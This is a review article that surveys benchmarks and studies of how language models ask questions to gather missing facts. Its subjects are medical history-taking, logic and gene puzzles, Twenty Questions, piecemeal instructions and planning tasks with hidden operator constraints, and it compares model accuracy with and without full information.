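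The ten models did worst on the rare-disease collection, where their average accuracy fell by two thirds, from 40.2% with full information to 13.4% when they had to gather it by interview. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 37.0%.

GPT-5 uncovered less evidence than Llama 3.1 8B but was more than twice as accurate. Within the Qwen2.5 family, increasing the size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy in interviews by about 10 points but did not change how much evidence the models uncovered. Long and colleagues conclude that diagnosing and drawing out evidence are partly separate abilities, and that the larger models improved mostly at diagnosing.

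GPT-5's low coverage could also mean that a good diagnostician needs fewer facts. The measure gives every listed fact the same weight, so a routine negative finding counts as much as the decisive biopsy. Long and colleagues acknowledge that different subsets of the facts could justify the same diagnosis. Full coverage may also be impossible in the longest cases. The hospital records average about 43 facts each, roughly half of them held by the patient, and drawing out the patient's half alone would take at least 11 of the 16 turns. Coverage of 35% on such a case is therefore better than it sounds. The comparison between Meditron and Llama is more informative, because the two share a base model and faced the same cases under the same limits.

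### REFINE: checking the diagnosis before giving it

Long and colleagues also tested a remedy that they call REFINE. It splits the doctor's work into four roles, each filled by a language model:

1. A collector questions the patient and orders tests until it judges that it has enough.
2. An organizer turns the findings into a structured summary.
3. A reasoner proposes a diagnosis from the summary.
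4. A verifier checks whether the evidence fully supports that diagnosis. If it doesn't, the verifier lists what is missing and sends the collector back to ask.

The loop ends when the verifier accepts the diagnosis or the turns run out. For example, if pneumonia were proposed with no chest X-ray on record, the verifier would send the diagnosis back and request an X-ray. This is meant to prevent premature closure, in which the interview ends at the first plausible diagnosis.

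With GPT-5-mini in all four roles, average coverage rose from 39.8% to 56.4% and accuracy from 40.7% to 51.5%. The accuracy gain is about a third of what the model loses when it has to gather the information itself. Qwen2.5 72B gained 7 points of accuracy, and Qwen2.5 7B gained 4.

The verifier may account for little of this improvement. Long and colleagues also ran a simpler method from the CRAFT-MD work, in which the model conducts the whole interview, summarizes it, and diagnoses from the summary. GPT-5-mini averaged 51.0% that way, half a point below REFINE, so most of its improvement seems to come from separating the interview from the diagnosis. The verifier raised coverage by a few more points, but the additional facts rarely changed the answer. With the small Qwen model, accuracy rose under REFINE even though coverage fell from 50.1% to 46.0%, so a fuller interview can't explain that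 gain.

Mixing models worked better. When Qwen2.5 7B collected the evidence and GPT-5-mini did everything else, coverage reached 63.9% and accuracy 58.2%, slightly above the much stronger GPT-5's results in an ordinary interview. With the roles reversed, accuracy was only 27.1%. Hx2Dx Arena's transcript transfer showed that weak diagnosticians benefit from a better interviewer. This pairing shows that a weak diagnostician can also interview well when another model identifies what is missing and interprets the answers.

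Allowing more turns helped less. In a trial with Qwen2.5 72B on the difficult published cases, accuracy and coverage rose steeply over the first few turns and then levelled off. They levelled off later with REFINE than without it.

### Patients who are vague, forgetful or say little

The simulated patients in these tests know every fact in their script, understand the question and give the same answer each time. This makes them more reliable than real patients, who forget symptoms, misunderstand questions, play down problems or mention something important only as they are leaving.

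In *3MDBench*, Sviridov, Miftakhova and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated patient one of four temperaments, ranging from talkative to passive. The 3,013 cases imitate online consultations, and each includes a photograph, such as a picture of a rash. The researchers scored models by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed diagnoses and false ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.4 from the photograph and the first complaint, 54.2 after a conversation, and 66.8 when it received all the complaints at once. The conversation therefore gave less than a quarter of the improvement that came from having all the complaints. When the model reasoned privately before each reply, its score after a conversation rose to 56.9.

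Temperament made no statistically significant difference to these scores. Passive patients gave short answers and volunteered nothing. Their conversations ran about four turns shorter, and the model rarely probed further to compensate, but their scores were only slightly lower. This is mildly reassuring at best, because none of the patients had forgotten anything and GPT-4o-mini had invented their detailed symptoms.

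*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that can test forgetfulness properly. It draws on 1.3 million synthetic cases, about 68,000 real emergency-department patients and 415 published cases. The real patients represent people who might have consulted a chatbot instead, so the dataset includes only those who arrived without an ambulance and could describe their pain.

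The dataset stores the facts about each patient separately from what the patient says. A model trained to write like a chatbot user, with the usual hedging and imprecision, writes the patient's sentences in advance. "I have been experiencing blurred vision" might become "I can't even read," or a report of what the patient's wife has noticed. During the interview, another model only selects from these sentences, which keeps it from inventing symptoms. Researchers can hide a fact to create a forgetful patient, or rewrite the sentences to create a vague one, without changing the disease. The records also distinguish symptoms the patient denies from those that never came up, so researchers can detect when a model treats an unmentioned symptom as denied.

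Because each symptom has a standard medical code, software can compare a model's questions with the diseases they would help to identify. Chouayfati and colleagues give the example of a patient who has had a headache for three weeks. One examiner asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain and vision, and finds giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. Another asks only about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. The software would flag the second examiner's questions as anchoring because they all fit that diagnosis.

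*MTDiag* offers a design for an experiment but does not yet report scores for any model as examiner. Its first release contains only a standard set of sentences for each patient, and most of the vague and forgetful variants have not been made. It is not known how much vague or forgetful patients add to the loss in performance that occurs when a model has to gather information itself.

### Doctors who also had to ask

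A few studies also had doctors conduct interviews, as a baseline for the models. The strongest evidence for the models comes from AMIE, Google's system for medical conversation. Tao Tu and others compared it with 20 primary care doctors in a 2025 *Nature* paper. AMIE and the doctors held text consultations with trained actors, who played patients from 159 scenarios and didn't know whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. The format copied medical schools' practical exams, and the assessment covered history-taking, diagnosis, management, communication and empathy, as *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* notes. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

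The test conditions favoured AMIE, which had been trained on thousands of simulated chats, whereas doctors seldom consult by typing and could neither see nor examine the patient. AMIE's advantage also owed less to its questions than the headline result suggests, because it diagnosed the cases about as well from the doctors' conversations as from its own. It had gathered roughly as much useful information as the doctors and interpreted it better. Matching doctors at gathering information is still a respectable result, and it is evidence against the claim that language models can't take a history.

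AMIE's consultations involved no ordering of tests. In the sequential diagnosis benchmark that Nori and colleagues built at Microsoft, both the doctors and the models had to choose tests and each test had a price. Nori and colleagues recorded what the doctors, o3 and its five-doctor panel each spent, as well as how often they were right:

| Who diagnosed | Correct (%) | Average cost of tests and visits |
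|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

Organizing o3 as a panel cut its spending by about 70% while barely changing its accuracy, the clearest case of better questioning saving money. On its own, o3 reached the right answer by ordering tests freely, which a benchmark without prices would not have penalized. The panel asked cheaper questions first and had a member whose job was to hold costs down.

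The comparison with doctors deserves less weight because these generalists worked without their usual aids and would normally have referred most of the patients to a specialist. The benchmark shows that a strong model can gather enough evidence to solve most of these cases. The models in Hx2Dx Arena did less well on cases from the same journal. The benchmark did not measure how many more cases o3 would have solved if it had been given the evidence.

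### When members of the public describe the symptoms

A randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 tested how ordinary people use language models, whereas AMIE's patients were actors who had rehearsed their parts and the patient in Microsoft's benchmark was a program. The trial's 1,298 participants read medical scenarios and had to decide what was wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, while a control group used any source they liked.

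Chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. When people consulted the same chatbots, the figure dropped below 35%. The rate of choosing the right course of action fell less, from a little over 56% to about 44%. People with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure.

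The 60-point fall is far larger than any in the simulated interviews, but only part of it comes from failing to gather information. Participants often left out important details, and the chatbots often answered without asking for them. In other conversations, the chatbot named a relevant condition, but the participant failed to pick it out from the alternatives or left it out of the final answer. The trial scored the participants' conclusions rather than the model's, which are what the tests with simulated patients score.

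The researchers also replaced the participants with language models. These simulated users identified a relevant condition about 60% of the time, much more often than the people did, and their results did not predict how the people would fare. This is a reason for caution about nearly every other figure in this field, since MediQ, CRAFT-MD, Hx2Dx Arena and the test by Long and colleagues all use programs as patients. Their comparisons between models may well hold up, but they probably understate the losses that occur when the patient is a person who doesn't know which details matter.

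Much of a doctor's skill lies in turning a patient's account into a structured summary, which these participants could not do. According to UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, clinicians learn this skill, and language models diagnose well from such summaries. A patient using a chatbot alone has no such summary unless the chatbot asks enough questions to write one.

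Newer products may do better, but one early result is poor. Chouayfati and colleagues cite a structured 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, in which it gave insufficiently urgent advice in up to 52% of emergencies and changed its recommendations when patients played down their symptoms. The test did not involve members of the public.

The participants in the *Nature Medicine* trial were not ill either. They worked from a written scenario, so they might have been unable to answer a chatbot's good follow-up question when a real patient could have. But they also had the relevant facts in front of them in clear prose, which real patients do not.

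## Puzzles in which the missing facts are known exactly

A model can do fairly well in a simulated interview by guessing. Huang and colleagues showed that a Qwen3 model got roughly 60% to 70% of MediQ's cases right without asking anything. Long and colleagues counted the facts a model uncovers, but this only partly solves the problem, because nobody can say exactly which facts in a medical record the diagnosis depends on.

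Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems released in August 2026. It covers logic, arithmetic, gene networks, clinical guidelines and the game Twenty Questions. In the logic, arithmetic and gene problems, a computer can work out which facts would settle the answer and check whether a model has obtained them.

### One missing fact

MT-InfoSeek extends *QuestBench*, in which each problem lacks a single fact. For example, a logic problem might give three rules about Alice. If she is smart, she is jittery. If she is jittery and worried, she is pleasant. If she is pleasant, she is worried. Given that Alice is smart, is she pleasant? The model should ask whether she is worried. If she is, she must be pleasant by the second rule, and if she isn't, the third rule means she can't be. Asking whether she is jittery wouldn't help, since that already follows from her being smart.

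In *QuestBench*, the model picks its question from a list. Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best chose correctly over 80% of the time in school arithmetic, but only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and in planning how to stack blocks. The arithmetic problems were much smaller, averaging between three and four variables, compared with 38 in logic and 46 in planning. But size does not fully explain the gap, because models also chose the wrong question for problems they could solve once they had the missing fact. In the planning problems they rarely answered "not sure", even when that was an option.

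The strongest models can now reliably obtain a single missing fact. GPT-5 did so in all 400 of MT-InfoSeek's logic tasks with one missing fact, where it could ask several questions in a row and asked about two on average.

### Minimal sufficient sets

Real problems often lack several facts at once. Huang and colleagues call a set of unknown facts sufficient if learning them would settle the answer, whatever those facts turned out to be. A minimal sufficient set is the smallest such set, and its size, k, measures how much information is missing.

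In the guessing game with the shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle, suppose the player can ask only whether the hidden animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. No two of these traits separate all four animals. Gills and feathers, for example, don't distinguish the dolphin from the turtle. All three traits do separate them, so k is 3. The two-question solution described earlier relied on asking whether the animal is warm-blooded, which this version doesn't allow.

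The number k is how many questions the player needs in the worst case, and a lucky player may need fewer. If the animal is a shark, the question about gills identifies it immediately. Huang and colleagues give the penguin as the case that needs all three questions, but a question about feathers would identify it. The turtle is a better example because, if sharks count as egg-layers, the player has to rule out the other three animals one by one.

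### Three tests, and two scores for the last one

Huang and colleagues test three abilities separately. In the first test, the model reads a problem and estimates k. In the second, it names the facts it would need, without asking for them. In the third, it asks for one fact per turn, reads the reply and decides whether to ask again or answer.

The third test measures final accuracy, or whether the model's answer is right, and final sufficiency, or whether the facts it has by the end allow only one answer. A model that asks one useless question and then guesses correctly is accurate but doesn't have sufficient information.

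Each problem also appears once for every answer that its opening facts allow, which makes guessing less effective. For example, a logic problem about whether Alice is pleasant appears twice with identical opening facts, and she is pleasant in only one version. A model that always chose the answer that seemed more likely would be right half the time.

### Models notice a gap but underestimate it

Every logic problem in the set lacks at least one fact, and models wrongly said that nothing was missing 0.6% of the time. A model that always reported a gap would get a perfect score on this measure, so the low rate is weak evidence that models can detect missing facts. The test also can't show how often models would ask needless questions about a complete problem.

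The models were much worse at estimating k, the number of missing facts. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, models underestimated k more than four times as often as they overestimated it. This comparison is fair because the available answers ran from zero to four, so two were too low and two were too high.

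Naming the missing facts was harder still. When models could choose up to four facts, none named the exact set more than 40% of the time with two missing, or 20% with three. The scoring explains part of this failure. The prompt requires the most informative combination but not the smallest one, so a model that adds an extra fact has followed its instructions but gets no credit. With one fact missing, GPT-5 included it in 64.5% of its answers but named it alone in only 31%.

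Telling models k, the number of missing facts, removes that problem because they must then name exactly k facts, but it helped only modestly. With two facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 22% to 34.5%. With three missing, GPT-5 stayed at about 17%, although it named nearly half of the right facts on average.

Nearly all the logic problems (97%) also have several minimal sufficient sets, more than eight on average. Huang and colleagues designated one set for each problem and ruled out questions that would complete another. The designated sets were slightly harder than most because they require longer chains of deduction. When four models repeated the three-fact problems with other sets designated, their final sufficiency rose by up to 7 points, though most changes were within the normal variation between runs.

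### Asking turn by turn

In the third test, a program answers the model's questions truthfully but as unhelpfully as the rules allow. The prompt includes a warning that the opening facts are insufficient and an instruction to ask before answering. The table shows logic results for eight of the 15 models and settings tested, with final sufficiency labeled "Enough facts".

| Model | Enough facts, k = 1 (%) | Enough facts, k = 3 (%) | Correct answer, k = 3 (%) | Average questions, k = 3 |
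|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 4.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 97.8 | 90.3 | 95.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3 | 85.8 | 93.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 96.8 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.8 | 56.0 | 71.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5 | 40.5 | 67.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 38.0 | 69.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.0 | 27.5 | 61.8 | 3.7 |

GPT-5 obtained enough facts in 95.5% of the three-fact tasks. It could rarely name the right three in advance, but each reply helped it choose the next question. In about four fifths of these conversations, it kept asking questions after it had enough facts, though the puzzles don't penalize this.

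Final accuracy understates how much models differ in how often they have enough facts to answer. Gemini 3 Flash answered 67.5% of the three-fact tasks correctly, but had enough facts in only 40.5%. If it had always been right when it had enough facts and guessed with a 50% chance of success otherwise, it would have scored about 70%. The same calculation gives 64% for Qwen3 30B, close to its actual 61.8%. Both models' errors therefore seem to come almost entirely from missing facts.

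When Huang and colleagues supplied the missing facts, Qwen3 30B solved 97.6% of the three-fact problems, about 36 points more than when it had to gather the facts itself. For gpt-oss-120B, the difference was about 5 points. Both models could do the logic, but they differed in how well they collected the facts.

The ranking of models by skill at asking also varied with the subject, so a ranking from one kind of puzzle is a poor guide to how well models will ask questions in another. In one group of gene problems, the model must work out which stable pattern of active and inactive genes a network will settle into, and it can ask about genes' starting values. With four values missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained enough of them 90.6% of the time and GPT-5 62.8%, although GPT-5 had been far ahead in logic.

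### Stopping early matters more than a bad first question

To test how much harm comes from stopping too soon, Huang and colleagues gave models problems with three missing facts and rejected any answer given before the model had asked three questions. The models could still ask whatever they liked. Qwen3 30B then obtained enough facts in 53.2% of tasks, up from 27.5%, and Qwen3 4B rose from 56% to 65.7%. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B showed no significant change. Early stopping explains a large part of Qwen3 30B's failure, but the model still lacked necessary facts in almost half the tasks, so it was also asking the wrong questions. The models could also tell from a rejection that they didn't yet know enough, and ordinary users can't be relied on to give that signal.

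The warning in the prompt had a similar effect on smaller models. Removing it lowered Qwen3 4B's final sufficiency by 14 points on the logic puzzles but barely changed GPT-5-mini's.

A bad first question had little effect on whether models eventually obtained enough facts. Huang and colleagues compared logic conversations in which the first question requested a needed fact with ones in which the first question missed but the second requested one. The rates of ending with enough facts were within 5 percentage points of each other for 12 of 14 models, and within 10 for all 14. This comparison somewhat overstates how well models recover, because it excludes conversations in which the second question also missed.

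Across models, asking good questions in the first three turns correlated with success when one fact was missing (0.60) but not when three were missing. As the number of missing facts (k) rose, the correlation between the number of questions asked and success increased from 0.19 to 0.66. These correlations come from only 14 models and don't show that asking more questions causes success, but the experiment with rejected answers suggests that it does for some models.

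### The order of questions in clinical pathways

The clinical problems come from 59 decision trees in textbooks and guidelines. Each tree starts with a complaint and branches according to symptoms and test results until it reaches a diagnosis or recommendation. Huang and colleagues hide the last one to four findings on a branch. They give the model a list of possible recommendations and a list of questions it may ask, some of which are distractors from unrelated trees.

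Huang and colleagues give the example of a 35-year-old with arm pain. The doctor first asks where the pain is worst. The patient says the hand, and the doctor asks whether the fingers change color in the cold, which would suggest Raynaud's phenomenon, a circulation problem. They don't, so the doctor asks whether a finger clicks or catches when it bends. It does, and the diagnosis is trigger finger. If the pain had been worst in the forearm, the question about fingers changing color would have been irrelevant.

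Models were more accurate when they asked in the order of the tree, even in conversations where they had collected every hidden finding. The difference was larger with more missing findings and more distractors. Collecting more of the needed findings was the strongest predictor of a correct answer, and asking in the right order was generally second.

Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect of missing facts, because a model that knows the guideline tends both to follow its order and to choose the right recommendation. The facts gathered are the same in any order. Shuffling the exchanges in finished conversations and then asking a model for its recommendation would show whether order matters by itself.

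Accuracy rose substantially when models could read the decision trees, so medical knowledge matters. Without the trees, and with four findings hidden among distractors, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right recommendation 77.5% of the time and GPT-5 65.6%. The program that answers the questions is a language model that matches each question to a finding on the branch, and it adds some error. In a manual check of 200 replies, 7% were clear mismatches, such as treating a question about the type of hair loss as one about how long it had lasted.

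### Twenty Questions

Twenty Questions has no fixed list of facts to request, so k and minimal sufficient sets don't apply. The model writes its own yes-or-no questions, and an examiner program answers yes or no, or replies that the question applies only partly or not at all. Huang and colleagues used 111 everyday targets, such as animals, places and foods, and 200 other objects. They calculated each question's expected information gain over a list of possible targets that the players never saw.

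The best player, GPT-5, identified 54% of the everyday targets and 42% of the objects when GPT-5-mini was the examiner. The everyday list contained 405 possibilities, so halving the list nine times would have been enough to identify any target. Most models narrowed the possibilities quickly at first, then made little progress once the remaining candidates were similar.

Models whose questions were about equally informative could still differ in accuracy. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each asked questions that should have removed about a fifth of the remaining uncertainty, but GPT-5 identified 54% of the everyday targets and GPT-5-mini identified 42%. This comparison is weak evidence, because both models scored 39.6% when a Qwen model was the examiner.

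Transcript transfer, which gives different models the same finished games, provides firmer evidence. Stronger models named the target more reliably from these games, so some failures come from misusing the answers. Faulty replies by the examiner, GPT-5-mini, are an unlikely cause. On the 1,669 questions where two other models agreed on a definite yes or no, its replies contradicted them only 0.1% of the time.

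### When the facts arrive in pieces without being requested

Models may do worse when they must gather missing facts partly because the facts arrive over the course of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models all the facts a little at a time, whether or not they asked for them.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the piecemeal version, the model first receives only the question of how long Jay will take. A simulated user then reveals at most one further fact per turn. A model that responds as soon as it has the hourly rate and the target will answer three hours, and must revise that answer when the user reveals the melting.

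Laban and colleagues did this with 600 instructions covering programming, database queries, function calls, arithmetic, table captions, and summaries. They ran each of 15 models ten times on every instruction in each condition. On average, the models lost 39% of their original score when the facts arrived piecemeal. This is a relative loss, so it can't be compared directly with losses from having to gather information that are measured in percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, fell 21 points in arithmetic, from 91.7% to 70.7%, and 47 points in database queries.

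Two further conditions tested whether repeating the facts would help. The table gives average scores over programming, database queries, function calls and arithmetic.

| How the facts arrive | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then all repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
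| One new piece per turn, with all earlier ones repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Putting the pieces in a single list barely lowered performance, so rewording the instructions did not cause the loss. Repeating all the pieces in a final message recovered about half of what GPT-4o had lost. Since that message contained the whole task, the rest of the loss presumably came from the conversation before it. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then built on their own mistaken attempts. The loss appeared even in conversations of two turns.

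The models became much less consistent but only somewhat less capable. Their good runs, measured by the 90th percentile of scores on an instruction, scored 16% lower than with the full instruction. The gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

When Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the loss also persists when models can look up documents, partly because breaking up a question changes which documents the search finds.

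In an independent retest using the same six kinds of task, Li, Li and colleagues (2026, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*) found average losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3 14B. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, lost about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' results, so the size of the effect depends on the details of the test.

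The retest also replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and asked for a new final answer. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average. They rose by 22 points for function calls but fell by 13 points for programming, where an earlier draft is often useful. A model's own earlier replies therefore seem to explain only a small part of the average loss.

### How much of the gathering loss could this explain?

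Models lose 14 to 22 points when the facts arrive piecemeal. That is about as much as the 19.8 points that Long and colleagues' models lost on average when they had to interview patients, and more than half of the typical loss in Hx2Dx Arena. Judging by size alone, piecemeal delivery could explain most of the loss in interviews, but much of the piecemeal loss comes from answering before all the facts have arrived. In an interview, that mistake ends the questioning and is itself a failure to gather information, so subtracting the piecemeal loss from the interview loss would remove part of what the interview is meant to measure.

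More direct checks suggest a smaller share. In CRAFT-MD, rewriting GPT-4's interviews as summaries recovered at most about a fifth of its loss. The share looks smaller still in MT-InfoSeek's logic puzzles, because models that had enough facts almost always answered correctly. But models have less opportunity to get lost in these puzzle conversations than in a 50-turn medical interview. The conversations are short, and they contain only brief questions and replies because Huang and colleagues removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns.

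In the logic and gene problems, with the same limit on total questions, models often obtained more of the necessary facts by asking over several turns than by asking everything at once, because they could use each reply to choose the next question.

Arithmetic was an exception. Qwen3 30B did much better on the harder equation problems when it could request all the missing numbers at once. Limited to one request per turn, it asked for about one number on average when four were missing, and had enough information to solve the problem only 26% of the time.

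## Planning for an operator who knows facts the records omit

A missing fact leaves the answer to a logic puzzle open, but its effect on a plan varies. A dispatcher who doesn't know that a road is closed might choose a route that nobody can drive, or might still choose the best route because it doesn't use that road. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test that calculates how much each missing fact matters. Its 43 planning tasks include routing vans, assigning nurses and blending candy.

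*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the closest earlier test, OR-Clarify, which consists of 100 incomplete business problems with 178 withheld facts. Each fact has a severity label based on judgment. The highest label goes to facts such as whether a delivery route must return to its starting point. OR-Clarify gives models credit for asking about each fact but, unlike Ask2Decide, doesn't score the plan they would then make.

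### A morning of rides, from request to scored plan

In the dial-a-ride task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles. The operator asks for the shortest total distance and supplies the organization's records, which include addresses, time windows and vehicle capacities. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 11:40.

The operator also has five notes about facts that the records omit. Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, and vehicle 2 by 10:40. A passenger called Peter has a companion. Under an unwritten standing rule, no ride may last longer than 25 minutes.

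The agent can question the operator and run a solver, a program that finds the best plan under the constraints it receives. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?" but can learn about the 10:00 deadline by asking when vehicle 1 has to be back. The operator can send at most 15 messages. The agent is told that its first plan counts, so it should ask before planning. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

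A separate program, the judge, checks every plan against the records with all the notes applied. If an agent relied only on the records and brought vehicle 1 back at 11:30, its plan would be infeasible.

Most of the hidden facts were written by hand, and the rest were generated from templates. They are modeled on the reasons real records are wrong or incomplete: unwritten rules, accidents, new orders, system changes and clerical errors. In one task, a truck has broken down that morning. In another, the records still list a care worker as qualified after her certificate has lapsed.

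### The regret of not knowing

The judge gives each plan a loss between 0 and 1. An infeasible plan has a loss of 1. For any other plan, when the goal is to keep a cost such as distance low:

loss = (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan) / cost of the best plan

If the best plan covers 100 km and the agent's plan covers 120 km, the loss is 0.2. Losses above 1 count as 1.

Tang and colleagues then calculate what it costs not to know a fact. An agent that hasn't asked about a fact faces two possible problems, one in which the fact holds and one in which the records are right, and must choose a single plan for both. The solver finds the safest plan, the one whose worse result is as good as possible:

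regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero and asking cannot improve the decision. Leonard Savage introduced this measure, minimax regret, in 1951. Unlike the value of information, it does not require an estimate of how likely the fact is to be true.

For an agent that knows only the records, vehicle 1's 10:00 deadline has a regret of 0.353. Meeting the deadline makes the shortest plan 35.3% longer, so an agent that meets it just in case might drive that much farther than necessary. For an agent that knows all the other hidden facts, the regret is only 0.007, because those facts change the problem so much that bringing vehicle 1 back early adds just 0.7% to the distance. The 25-minute limit shows the opposite pattern, with a regret of zero for an agent that knows only the records and 0.141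 for one that knows all the other hidden facts.

But an agent can lose a lot by ignoring a fact, even one with low regret. An agent that knew everything except vehicle 1's deadline and chose the shortest route for an 11:40 return would miss the 10:00 deadline, for a loss of 1. The regret of 0.007 applies only to an agent that suspects an earlier deadline and plans for it. Regret therefore measures the loss of a perfectly cautious planner, which can be far less than that of a planner that trusts the records.

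Facts can also change the result of a plan without changing which plan is best. In the candy-blending task, the best possible profit is $2,800 today, but would be $3,250 if glucose syrup were still at its recorded price. The new price lowers profit by $450, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the regret is zero. The price of maltose also affects which blend is best. At its recorded price, the best possible profit would be $5,110, about 80% more than today's, but the regret is only 0.093 because no blend could avoid most of that loss.

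Many of the relevant facts have a twin, a similar fact about another object that leaves the best plan unchanged. For example, the twin of vehicle 1's deadline is vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline, which sounds equally important. The 43 tasks contain 131 relevant facts, 95 twins and nine other irrelevant facts. An agent that works out what its plan depends on should learn a larger share of the relevant facts than of the twins, while one that asks about everything should learn both at the same rate.

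### Four models, with and without the hidden facts

Tang and colleagues ran four models on every task in both conditions. With full information, each model submitted a single plan. The gathering loss here is how much higher the loss of a model's first plan was when it had to ask than the loss of its plan with full information.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible (%) | First-plan loss | Full-information loss | Gathering loss | Final-plan loss |
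|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

When the models had all the facts, their plans were infeasible on 5% to 28% of tasks, compared with 58% to 98% for their first plans when they had to ask for missing facts. Infeasible plans account for nearly all the loss in the table, so the models rarely submitted a plan that was feasible but wasteful.

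GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly with full information, with a loss of 0.05, but its loss rose to 0.60 when it had to ask for the missing facts. Even on the eight easiest tasks, where the records list six or seven candidate plans and the model only has to pick one, its loss rose from 0 to 0.18. GLM-5.3 Flash, which interviewed best in Hx2Dx Arena, asked almost no questions here.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the smallest gathering loss, but this doesn't make it the best at asking. Loss cannot exceed 1, so a model that plans badly even with full information has less room to get worse. On the 17 large tasks that make up most of the hardest group, DeepSeek's loss was 0.65 with full information and 1.0 when it had to ask.

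These results come from a single run of each model on each task, and Tang and colleagues describe the benchmark as ongoing work. With 43 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-6.1 Sol's first-plan loss runs from 0.46 to 0.74. The interval is too wide to rank models with similar losses, but it lies far above the model's average loss with full information.

### Relevant facts and their twins

The next table shows the share of relevant facts and twins that the operator had disclosed before the first plan.

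| Model | Relevant facts, all tasks (%) | Twins, all tasks (%) | Relevant facts, large tasks (%) | Twins, large tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 41 | 37 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39 | 32 | 31 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43 | 38 | 26 | 27 |

Over all 43 tasks, these models learned relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than they learned the twins. The operator sometimes mentioned a fact that the model hadn't asked about, but counting only the facts that a question targeted gives almost the same gap, 5 to 12 points. GLM-5.3 Flash learned 3% of the relevant facts and none of the twins.

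A model that learns half of the relevant facts can still fail most tasks, because each task has about three such facts and missing one often makes the plan infeasible. If the model had an independent 50% chance of learning each of three facts, it would learn all three one time in eight.

On the 17 large tasks, the preference for relevant facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions per task (11.2) than on the small tasks, but learned slightly more of the twins than of the relevant facts. The large tasks involve many named flights, ships or clients, so the model has far more objects to ask about without being allowed more messages.

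The averages imply that GPT-6.1 Sol did considerably better on the other 26 tasks, learning roughly 62% of the relevant facts and 42% of the twins. It therefore seems able to tell which facts matter when the problem is small enough. Tang and colleagues call the preference weak, which describes the overall average better than it describes those tasks.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because whether a fact is a twin depends on the operator's answer. Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline made no difference, but a 9:30 deadline might have. An agent that doesn't know the answer could have good reason to ask about both vehicles, so even an ideal questioner would learn some twins. Ask2Decide has no score for such a questioner and didn't test people in the agent's role, so it is unclear how large a preference a good planner would show.

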